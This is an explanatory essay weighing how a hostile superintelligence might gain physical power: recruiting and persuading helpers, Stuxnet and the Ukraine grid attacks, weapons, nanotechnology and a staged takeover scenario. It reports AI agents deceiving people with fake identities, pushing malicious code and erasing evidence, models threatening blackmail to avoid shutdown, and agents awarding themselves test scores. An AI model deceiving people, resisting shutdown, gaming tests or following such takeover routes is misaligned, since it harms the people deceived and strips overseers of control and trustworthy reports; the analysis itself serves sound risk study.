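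Luna was a poor manager. It lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask for someone to come in. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon told it to check the policy. An employee called Luna "a damn near non-entity" and told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

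Mona, the AI agent in charge of Andon's café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. According to Andon's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. An AI with little physical intuition would need workers who understand the job well enough to correct its mistakes. A hostile AI would also need to keep its plans secret, but the less it told its workers about the job, the less able they would be to correct it.

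Andon, a real company, formally employs Luna's staff, guarantees their pay and reviewed the dismissal before carrying it out. The shop is therefore weak evidence that an agent could employ people on its own. A superintelligence would not forget things as Luna did, but it would still have to find a company like Andon or fake one.

### What persuasion can do

Persuasion can work without money, but it requires access to people and a fair amount of their attention. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current models are, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was an AI or a human.

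The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI models moved it another 4.6 points. The models' advantage seems to come from volume, since they wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

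The fourth experiment measured what people did, which matters more to an AI that needs helpers. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or had an unrelated conversation, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated conversation, talking to a canvasser raised donations by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised them by about 21 pence. The AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers according to the original abstract, and slightly more than three times as effective according to the figures in the revised version.

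When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after four and a half months. All the conversations took place by text between strangers, and the participants had agreed to take part for pay.

A skeptic can fairly object that people's willingness to give 21 pence to a well-known charity is little evidence that they would help to kill somebody. The participants risked no arrest and hurt nobody, and no experiment has shown that AI can persuade ordinary people to commit serious violence. But an AI might only need smaller favours, such as a clerk skipping a check or a technician plugging in a device. For those, it hardly matters that persuasion fades, because a person who later regrets the favour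 has already done it.

### Deception and blackmail

Deception lets an AI recruit people who would refuse if they knew the truth. The AI has to give them a false identity or a false story, and the deception fails when somebody checks what it told them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uncovered a real attempt in July 2026. AISI had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models, and its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35.

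In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. It also sent people messages and files, some containing harmful code. The Record reports that when a GitHub user publicly identified the malicious code, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, claimed it had included the code by accident and arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look independent. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

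AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent cases.

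Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it looked for people to deceive because that seemed to be a way to finish the exercise. It failed because people read the code carefully. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Maintainers are unusually hard to deceive because checking strangers' code is part of their job, and most people have no such duty. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist, misled by a language model that was not trying to gather a crowd.

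Blackmail is harder to keep quiet, because the victim knows that somebody is using them. The AI needs a secret whose exposure the victim fears more than committing the crime, and it must be able to expose that secret. In 2025, Anthropic reported simulated tests in which models from several companies threatened to reveal a fictional manager's affair to stop him from shutting them down. No real person received a threat, and the experimenters had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options. An AI that could read stolen email would probably find plenty of secrets. But every victim has a reason to go to the police, and a stronger one if the AI demands something visibly dangerous.

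### Willing allies

*Memetic Judo #2* also lists people who would help knowingly. Some would believe the AI was harmless or on their side, and others, such as terrorists, would want the harm it planned to cause. An AI could be more open with these people, but it would first have to find them without attracting anyone else's attention.

Yudkowsky and Soares point to the users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a flattering model, after OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT. They argue that if a model won that much loyalty without trying, a smart AI that was trying could win far more. That seems likely, but complaining to a company takes little effort and carries little risk, so the number of people who will do it is a poor guide to the number who would risk prison.

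Krook describes a case that went much further. Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." In December 2021, he took a crossbow to the grounds of a royal residence, where police arrested him. According to Krook, the judge found that Chail acted partly because the chatbot had encouraged him.

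Chail already had his plan when he told the chatbot about it, and he never reached the Queen. Someone who already wants to kill is easier to encourage than an ordinary person, but may be a bad accomplice. Police and intelligence services are also looking for such people, so an AI that searched for terrorists could easily recruit an informer.

### How many unwitting helpers a plot could use

Skeptics argue that accomplices defect, ask questions and get caught. Critics of this argument reply that people can help without knowing what they are helping with. In 2017, for example, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they had thought they were taking part in a prank for a television show. But the plot killed only one man, and it needed other people who knew about the nerve agent.

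A plot against all of humanity would probably need more helpers, any of whom might notice. Suppose each helper independently has a probability *s* of raising an alarm that stops the plot. The chance that none of *n* helpers does so is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. If *s* is 0.01, an invented figure, the plot has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding such an alarm with 10 helpers, 50 per cent with 69 and 37 per cent with 100. If *s* is 0.001, the chance falls to 50 per cent at about 693 helpers.

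An AI could split the work into smaller pieces so that each looked more innocent, but then it would need more people. Cutting every job into ten parts and giving each part to a different person helps only if each part is less than about a tenth as likely to expose the plot as the whole job.

The probability *s* also covers two steps, because a helper has to notice something and somebody has to act on the warning. OpenAI's message about the Australian breach went unread for about 36 hours, and the agent in AISI's test carried on after a GitHub user had exposed its code. If 1 per cent of helpers notice something and 10 per cent of warnings have any effect, *s* is 0.001.

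Real helpers would not be independent or equally likely to notice something wrong. One worker's post on a public forum could lead others to recognise their own jobs, which favours the skeptic. Suspicion also tends to concentrate on a few tasks. Few people would question a customer who rents a warehouse, but suppliers of restricted materials have to ask who is buying. An AI could therefore arrange nearly every task it needed and still fail because it could not make one of them look harmless.

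Fear of punishment offers less protection against an AI that recruits people than against a human gang. Krook explains that a worker who does not know an errand is part of a crime may lack criminal intent, and that the law does not recognise intent in an AI. He proposes making workers and users strictly liable for commonly known risks. That would give them a reason to ask more questions, though it would be hard on a courier who had no way to find out the answers.

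The number of helpers also depends on the project. Munkittrick's giant factory would involve thousands of people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. If there are only two helpers, the skeptic can't rely much on their number and has to argue instead that they would notice what they were making or that what they made would not kill everyone.

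Very large groups can do lethal work without knowing it. Most of the more than 100,000 people employed by the Manhattan Project did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. But the project had the authority of the US Army and wartime secrecy rules, its workers had good reason to think they were serving their country, and Soviet spies still found out about it. An AI that had secretly gained control of a large company or a weapons programme might have similar cover, but one that hired strangers through a website would not.

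## Equipment and weapons that can be reached through networks

An AI would need fewer human helpers if it could take over machines that computers already control. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) told Shermer that a superintelligence would not need a Terminator-like body because it could act through any electronic equipment it could reach, including satellites, laboratory instruments and nuclear early-warning systems. That is true almost by definition, so the dispute is about which devices an AI could reach and what it could do with them.

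Software usually operates heavy machinery through an industrial controller, a small computer that runs equipment such as pumps, breakers or centrifuges. The controller repeatedly reads sensors, works out a response from the instructions engineers have loaded, and sends signals to motors and valves, often many times a second. At a waterworks, a controller might start a pump when the water in a tank drops below one mark and stop it at a higher one. The tank overflows if somebody raises the upper mark too far, or if the instructions are right but the sensor reports too low a level.

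In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial control systems, describes three layers in a cyberattack on physical equipment. Code spreads through ordinary computers and networks, then manipulates the controllers, which causes damage in the machinery they run. Attackers need a weakness at every layer. The AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 never got beyond ordinary computers. Many plants also have separate protection systems that shut equipment down when something goes wrong, and some protective devices, such as fuses and spring-loaded relief valves, contain no software.

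### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm, is the best-documented case of code that broke machines. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which drew on interviews with participants, the United States and Israel developed it to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the useful kind of uranium from the rest. The worm made the controllers run the centrifuges in ways that strained them until some broke.

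Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used international nuclear inspectors' reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of the plant's peak number. The New York Times reports a loss of nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 then spinning, but dates it to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm's discovery. Either the plant suffered two losses of about the same size or one of the dates is wrong. It is also uncertain whether Stuxnet caused the earlier loss, because up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges failed every year anyway and Albright and colleagues could not rule out a badly made batch.

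The operators had trouble finding the cause because their screens showed nothing unusual. The New York Times reports that the code recorded normal operations for weeks and, during an attack, sent the control room signals that everything was fine. One of the planners said they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Langner found that only the more elaborate of the code's two versions replayed old readings. With the simpler one, any display of the centrifuges' speed would have stopped updating, which would have looked normal because the speed hardly ever changed. But he thought experienced staff could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protection in the centrifuge hall.

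An air gap separated the control systems at Natanz from the internet. Albright and colleagues concluded that Stuxnet must have arrived on a removable drive, perhaps carried by employees who did not know it was there. A source quoted by ProPublica gave a similar account, saying there is "always an idiot around" who is careless with a thumb drive. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reported instead that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic working for a front company. He supplied information about the plant and later helped to get the worm inside. Both accounts could be true, since the attackers used several versions over several years.

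In both accounts, a person carried the code in. An attack across an air gap is therefore possible, but the attacker has to find someone with access to the building who either does not know what they are carrying or does not object. A superintelligence could try this too, but it would face the difficulties of any plot that involves accomplices.

An air gap also takes away the feedback that lets an AI agent correct a failed attempt. The code inside Natanz had to follow a plan written in advance. An AI could not avoid this by sending in a copy of itself to run on the controllers, because today's large models need vastly more computing power than a controller has. It could write code that prepared for more possibilities than human programmers would think of, but it would still have to guess at conditions inside the plant.

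### What the attack cost and what it achieved

To reduce the guesswork, the attackers first sent in code to map how the plant's computers controlled the centrifuges. They then built a replica of the system with centrifuges that Libya had surrendered in 2003, and tested the worm on it until the centrifuges broke. According to The New York Times, they spread the tests over several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not guess the purpose.

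Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University argues in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. She estimates that the attackers' costs were in the hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders' in the tens of millions, according to a discussion of her research at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. She thinks the attack set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months.

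The Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* estimates a longer delay, of about a year, and Langner estimates two years. Nobody outside Iran knows how fast the programme would otherwise have gone, which probably explains much of the disagreement. But even Langner thinks the attackers could not have gained much more by wrecking every running centrifuge at once, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in storage. He argues that the attackers chose small, repeated damage to confuse the engineers and make them doubt their own competence.

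Albright and his co-authors reached a similar view of Stuxnet's results in 2011. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that they found Iran kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. In a passage quoted by Iran Times, they also wrote that the limited damage suggests destroying centrifuges through a cyberattack may be harder than people commonly think.

Slayton's explanation for the high cost matters most for a superintelligence. Breaking into a computer requires knowledge of computers, but sabotaging a plant also requires knowledge of the process the computers control. Engineers pass much of that knowledge to one another without writing it down, so attackers need human spies to get it. Langner thinks this offers less protection. He accepts that Stuxnet was closely tailored to one plant, but says its tactics would work elsewhere and that attackers could copy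 them without a state's resources.

A superintelligence would remove part of the expense. Slayton says that skilled labour, such as that of hackers and nuclear engineers, accounts for most of the cost on both sides, and an AI that could copy itself would have plenty of it. It might also work out from physics some of what the spies had to steal. It would have more trouble learning that one pump at a particular plant has always run hot, or that the night shift leaves a certain valve half open. To learn such details, it would have to watch the plant's data for a long time or get an employee to talk. Slayton herself warns against complacency, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay the cost.

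### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They opened the breakers, the large switches that connect and disconnect power lines, at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). They had been preparing since May 2014. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, several people operated the breakers remotely. They struck all three companies within half an hour and then disabled some of the computers, apparently to slow the repairs.

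The outages lasted one to six hours, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a university course text. Staff restored service by operating equipment manually, but the companies were still working under constraints two months later, when American investigators published their account. The intruders had also got into three other Ukrainian organisations, whose operations carried on as usual, another sign that intruders can get into a network without disrupting physical work.

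A second attack blacked out part of Kyiv on the night of 17 December 2016, and this time nobody had to operate the breakers remotely. *Industroyer*, by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE in Estonia, explains that the attackers had set the software to act by itself at a chosen time. The city lost power equal to about a fifth of its consumption. Engineers switched to manual operation, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished after about an hour and a quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

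This is a clear counterexample to the idea that code can do nothing physical without somebody at the controls. People wrote the software and placed it in the substation, but the program itself then caused a blackout in a capital city. The outage was short, but CCDCOE notes that analysts thought the same software could have caused blackouts of several days or even physical damage, and that some of them took the attack for a trial run.

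How long an attacker can keep the power off depends heavily on how long repairs take. If each successful attack causes an outage of *R* hours, and the next one succeeds *U* hours after power returns, customers are without power for *R*/(*R* + *U*) of the time. With one six-hour outage a year, that is less than 0.1 per cent. To keep the power off half the time with six-hour outages, the attacker would have to succeed again within six hours of every restoration, even though engineers had already taken the breakers off computer control. But if an attack destroyed equipment that took a year to replace, one success every two years would be enough. Engineers in Ukraine could simply close the breakers again, and Iran had centrifuges in storage. A country with no spares and no one who remembered how to run the grid by hand would recover much more slowly.

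In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier says he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction, but he is concerned about AI and robots because they affect the world physically and are vulnerable to "class breaks". A class break is a flaw that lets an attacker into every system of the same type. If 20 power companies each have an even chance of resisting an attack, and their defences are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is about one in a million. If they all depend on the same piece of software, the chance that all 20 fail could be one in two.

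Many plants use the same equipment, and CCDCOE notes that the Ukrainian grid uses technology similar to that found around the world. But a flaw in shared equipment gives an attacker access only to that equipment. The attacker would still need to know what each plant uses it for, and engineers in thousands of places could repair the damage at the same time.

### What AI can do in simulated networks

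The attacks on Iran and Ukraine took teams of skilled people months or years. AI systems can now do some of the computer work alone. The British institute AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one range in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model did so in 6 of 10 in May.

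Ten attempts are too few to show how much the newer version had improved. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. Finishing even once is still impressive. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would have to complete each one about 96 per cent of the time to finish in 3 attempts out of 10, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish in 6. On the same assumptions, doubling the number of steps would cut the success rates from 30 and 60 per cent to 9 and 36 per cent. Real attackers can often retry a failed step if nobody notices the failure, which makes long chains easier than this calculation implies.

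In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's 2025 definition of that level covers models that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Although the classification is OpenAI's own, it is a strong reason to doubt that good computer security would keep out a superintelligence, since OpenAI thinks a far weaker AI already poses a serious threat to well-defended systems. The classification does not mean that Astra could run a power station or repeat what Stuxnet did.

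The people who build a cyber range normally make sure there is a way through it, while an attacker on a real network may find none. A failed attempt on a range has no consequences, and the attacker can start afresh, but a failed attempt at a defended plant may alert someone who disconnects the system. Success against simulated controllers would be better evidence about physical attacks than success in an office network. However, a simulation contains only the physics its builders put in, which is presumably why the makers of Stuxnet tested it by breaking real centrifuges.

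Some of the differences make real targets easier, and a badly run waterworks could well be easier to get through than a well-designed range. Plants keep old equipment in service for decades, and their owners may put off security updates that would interrupt production. The intruding agents of 2026 needed only basic methods to get into several real organisations.

AI can also help defend these systems. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean towards the view that attackers already have the advantage in cyberspace, but have reached no consensus. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that whether AI tools favour attackers or defenders will vary from tool to tool and depend on decisions about research and deployment. But in the scenario considered here, the best attacker would be the superintelligence itself, and the defenders would have only weaker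 AI systems or ones whose loyalty they could not be sure of.

### Nuclear weapons

Khlaaf's argument that nuclear systems are out of reach doesn't depend only on the air gap. She told CNN that engineers build these systems to a separate, strictly regulated standard, which often requires physical hardening. In the report carried by Scripps News, she also pointed out that somebody had to bring Stuxnet in on a USB drive. Critics cite the same fact to show that air gaps fail. Both sides describe the attack correctly, but they disagree about how hard it would be to get that close to a more important target.

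Getting close to a nuclear weapon would probably be much harder than getting close to the centrifuges at Natanz. An enrichment plant needs a steady supply of parts and mechanics, which the attackers exploited. Missile bases have fewer visitors and more guards, and a launch normally requires several people to act on an order they have checked. So Stuxnet does not show that a hostile AI could fire missiles, but outsiders cannot confirm that it would be impossible, because governments keep the details secret.

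An AI might have a better chance of misleading the people who control the weapons than of hacking the weapons themselves. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it. If he and his superiors had believed the report, air-gapping and hardening the missiles would not have helped. Warning systems need information from the outside world, so they cannot be as isolated as the weapons, but commanders can compare several independent sources before they act.

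Governments are also giving AI a larger role in this work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decisions about nuclear forces but must never make them. That November, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement still allows software to sort warnings and recommend responses. Such software could catch mistakes that a tired officer would miss. But an officer who had come to trust it and had only minutes to decide might accept a false alarm instead of rejecting it as Petrov did.

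Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on the security board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks people in AI worry about the wrong thing. He told CNN that very few of them know anything about nuclear weapons. AI certainly amplifies some of the risks of nuclear war, he said, but the material risk still lies in the weapons themselves. His point supports keeping fewer missiles ready to launch at short notice, which would reduce the danger from a hostile AI, a nervous general or a faulty satellite. It is weaker as an argument against worrying about AI, because if the weapons are already that dangerous, anything that makes their use more likely deserves attention.

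Soares fears an AI that could make its own weapons, and better security for existing weapons would not address that. But if the AI would not need existing weapons, nuclear arsenals are not evidence for his position, and he has to explain how the AI would make its own.

### Military drones

Drones look like a more promising target for an attacker because there are many of them and most receive commands by radio. Ukraine made more than two million in 2024, by its government's count, and planned to make far more in 2025. Schneier wrote in 2018 that robot soldiers worried him, but that existing autonomous weapons already posed most of the risks.

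But most of the drones in that count are small and short-lived. A typical attack drone carries one explosive charge, flies for less than half an hour and destroys itself when it hits something. A soldier first has to charge the battery, attach the explosive and carry the drone to the launch site. A pilot usually steers it through a camera. Some models can follow a target by themselves at the end of the flight, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link, but a person has generally chosen the target first. Other drones trail a long fibre-optic cable, so there is no radio link for an intruder to take over. Larger military drones are reusable but need crews to refuel, rearm and repair them.

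An AI that gained control of an army's drones through its networks would therefore command only those already armed, charged and ready to fly. That might be enough to kill many people in a few hours, especially if the attack came as a surprise. By the next day, it would need soldiers to prepare more drones, and the soldiers would know what the first ones had done. The number of drones in warehouses matters less than the number that can take off without help. That number could grow quickly, because armies have good reasons to want drones that launch and recharge themselves, such as protecting the people who now do this work.

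### From breaking things to controlling them

Network access is most useful for interrupting or damaging equipment. Keeping control of a power grid would be harder, since its operators could run it by hand, as operators in Ukraine did, and somebody would still have to replace its parts. The attackers at Natanz had access for years and could make the plant work badly, but they could not have made it enrich uranium for them against the wishes of its staff.

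Sienicki and Sienicki write that the claim that AI could cause severe disruption is weaker than the claim that it could kill everyone, and that anyone who makes the stronger claim has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. They also warn that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same systems. Cutting power, communications and transport in many countries at once would be far worse than the Kyiv blackout, because the people repairing each rely on the others.

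An attacker can sometimes get control by making threats instead. In May 2021, criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company itself shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid the attackers about $4.4 million, although they had never controlled the pipeline's equipment. A hostile AI could make similar demands, and it might ask for computers or laboratory access rather than money. The operators would then run the equipment for it as long as they thought obeying was safer than cutting the connection.

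## Whether a takeover needs technology that does not exist

An AI that could break into power stations and threaten their owners would still be far from ruling the world. Some skeptics think no amount of cleverness would get it there, and others think it could get there only with inventions from science fiction. Some critics of these skeptics reply that a superintelligence would make those inventions, while others reply that it could take over without them.

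### Intelligence and power

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wrote a commentary for CNA after Coxon's resignation, *How would AI kill all humans?*, which reviewed five ways it might happen. One was Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that sets out to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them, people included. Walsh replied that this story "confuses intelligence with power". He argued that the factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. He pointed out that people are already resisting data centres.

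Data centres are an awkward example for Walsh, because companies keep building them despite these obstacles. The owners apply for the permits and fight the lawsuits because they expect to make money, and an AI that wanted more computers could leave that work to them. Walsh's obstacles work best against someone who builds openly, obeys the courts and has no powerful allies. They would still slow an AI down, which would give people more time to notice it.

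Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, made a similar point in a 2016 talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He said that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier. He also said that in the 1930s Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to get rid of emus that were damaging crops.

Hawking could have asked somebody else to deal with the cat, and the AI in these arguments usually gets people to act for it too. The emus are a better example, but soldiers were not the only people hunting them. Bounties worked much better than the army did, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Settlers had already wiped out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island a century earlier. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives a similar case, reporting that humans have killed 80 per cent of chimpanzees in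 about a century, mainly through habitat destruction, poaching and disease, even though killing them is illegal. But people used guns, axes and ships to do these things, not intelligence alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, build an argument on that point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that humans have it mainly because of technology, since human power has grown enormously over thousands of years while human brains have hardly changed. They therefore care less about how intelligent an AI is than about what people let it control. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Claude's success against professional canvassers is some evidence against the prediction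 about persuasion, though the donations were tiny.

Tools do matter more than brains over a few thousand years. But somebody had to invent those tools, and chimpanzees did not, even though they have hands. An AI would also start with access to many tools that took people thousands of years to develop.

Part of this disagreement is about what "superintelligence" means. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. A superintelligence in this sense has power by definition, so Walsh's objection fails. But a skeptic who grants that such an AI exists has granted most of what was in dispute. If the word means only an AI that is far better than people at mental work, whether it would have power remains open.

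Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more thought. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the published science. Somebody has to do experiments, and those can go only as fast as cells and patients respond.

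If eight years of a ten-year research project are spent waiting for experiments, an infinitely fast thinker would save only the other two. To finish in one year, it would also have to cut the waiting from eight years to one, by choosing better experiments or running many at once.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can give in minutes an answer that might take a laboratory months or years. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly half a century. Bensinger and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within days was far better than any human. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go exactly. Nobody can simulate a new material or a foreign army that well.

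Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and used to lead safety work at the US government's AI agency, thinks this limit will matter less than Kelly expects. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says humans might have very little chance of competing even with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. He expects such a system to be good at learning from real-world experience. It would still need experiments, but perhaps far fewer than people do.

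### The nanotechnology answer

For many years, the best-known account of how an AI could gain power from almost nothing relied on molecular nanotechnology. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs molecules that form simple machines, has laboratories make the molecules, and gets an unsuspecting person to put them together. The simple machines then build better ones, until the AI no longer needs people or factories. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he imagined tiny diamond-like machines that multiply in the open and kill everyone at once. He called this a lower bound, meaning that a real superintelligence would probably think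 of something better.

The machines' ability to copy themselves matters more to this scenario than their small size. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one machine placing a million atoms a second would take about 1.6 billion years to make it. But suppose a machine weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and could copy itself every day. If every copy did the same and nothing ran short, the machines would weigh a tonne after 60 days. The scenario therefore removes the need for Munkittrick's giant factory and for nearly all the accomplices.

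Richard Smalley, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. He said the "fingers" controlling a chemical reaction would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around it, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of that kind, and pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which build molecules precisely inside living cells. A committee of the US National Academies was more cautious in 2006. It thought theorists could calculate some properties of such systems, but nobody could reliably predict how fast or how accurately they would eventually work.

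In 2023 a physicist who writes under the name titotal investigated the diamond version on the Effective Altruism Forum. Titotal found a long history of designs and simulations but little laboratory work, and no sign that anyone was close to building the machines. Researchers can move single atoms on a surface, but usually in a vacuum and often at very low temperatures, whereas the machines would have to multiply outdoors.

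Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells build with soft molecules in water, so they don't prove that diamond machines could do the same. A superintelligence could not make such machines if chemistry rules them out, and even if chemistry allows them, it would probably still have to run the slow experiments Kelly describes. Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that AI would learn to predict how proteins fold, and scientists now also use AI to design new proteins, but this has not led to self-copying machines. If a critic of the objection relies on nanotechnology alone, the whole argument depends on one unproven invention.

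### A takeover with ordinary machines

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that fairly straightforward advances in drones, robots, cyberweapons and biological weapons would be enough for a takeover, and that the real danger is a strategist that can use many of them together. Its scenario begins with a hostile superintelligence that is still only a set of numbers on a supercomputer.

The AI first gains influence over the company that runs it. The company uses it as an adviser on how to allocate resources and train new models, without understanding how the AI works. The advice is good, so the company gets ahead of its rivals and keeps the system secret to protect its lead.

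That was speculation in 2023, but AI agents have since gained control inside their own company on a small scale. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also took control of parts of OpenAI's internal systems and began giving themselves high test scores, as El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports from a lecture by Christiano. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that these events followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are large, and so is the difference in scale, since the agents controlled a set of tests while the AI in the scenario steers a company.

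Next, the AI secretly breaks into the other leading AI companies and makes their best systems loyal to it. The post cites Stuxnet's secret damage as evidence that this is plausible. Stuxnet is weak support, since its makers needed years of work and a replica of the plant to attack one site. Christiano's comment to Patel is better support. He said that security at the leading AI companies is too weak and that a very powerful model could well leak or be stolen. But stealing a rival's model is probably easier than altering it without its engineers noticing. The post adds that the AI might not need to hack anything if the companies' systems all developed similar goals, or if one of them bribed the rest.

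The AI then persuades a company to let it build useful robots and drones. They are profitable, so rival countries adopt them for their economies and armies. The AI may also stir up a war to make everyone automate faster. Within a few years, the machines do most of the work.

Robots that could replace a plumber or an army mechanic are the most ordinary part of the takeover story, because companies and armies want them anyway. But such robots do not exist. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Building the more capable robots would take a large advance in engineering, but nobody has argued that they are chemically impossible.

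Once the machines do most of the work, people cannot follow events without help from AI, and the hostile AI controls that help. Overseers see false information on their screens, as the operators at Natanz did. But people can also check some things in person. A general can send someone to count the tanks, and townspeople will notice if the food lorries stop coming. The deception would therefore have to be limited to a few well-chosen facts or to a short time.

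The AI attacks only after this, using drones, household robots, a disease, a rigged war between humans or several of these at once. The post treats killing people as easier than automating the economy. Even if none of these attacks could reach everyone, an AI that controlled the armies and factories would already have disempowered humanity.

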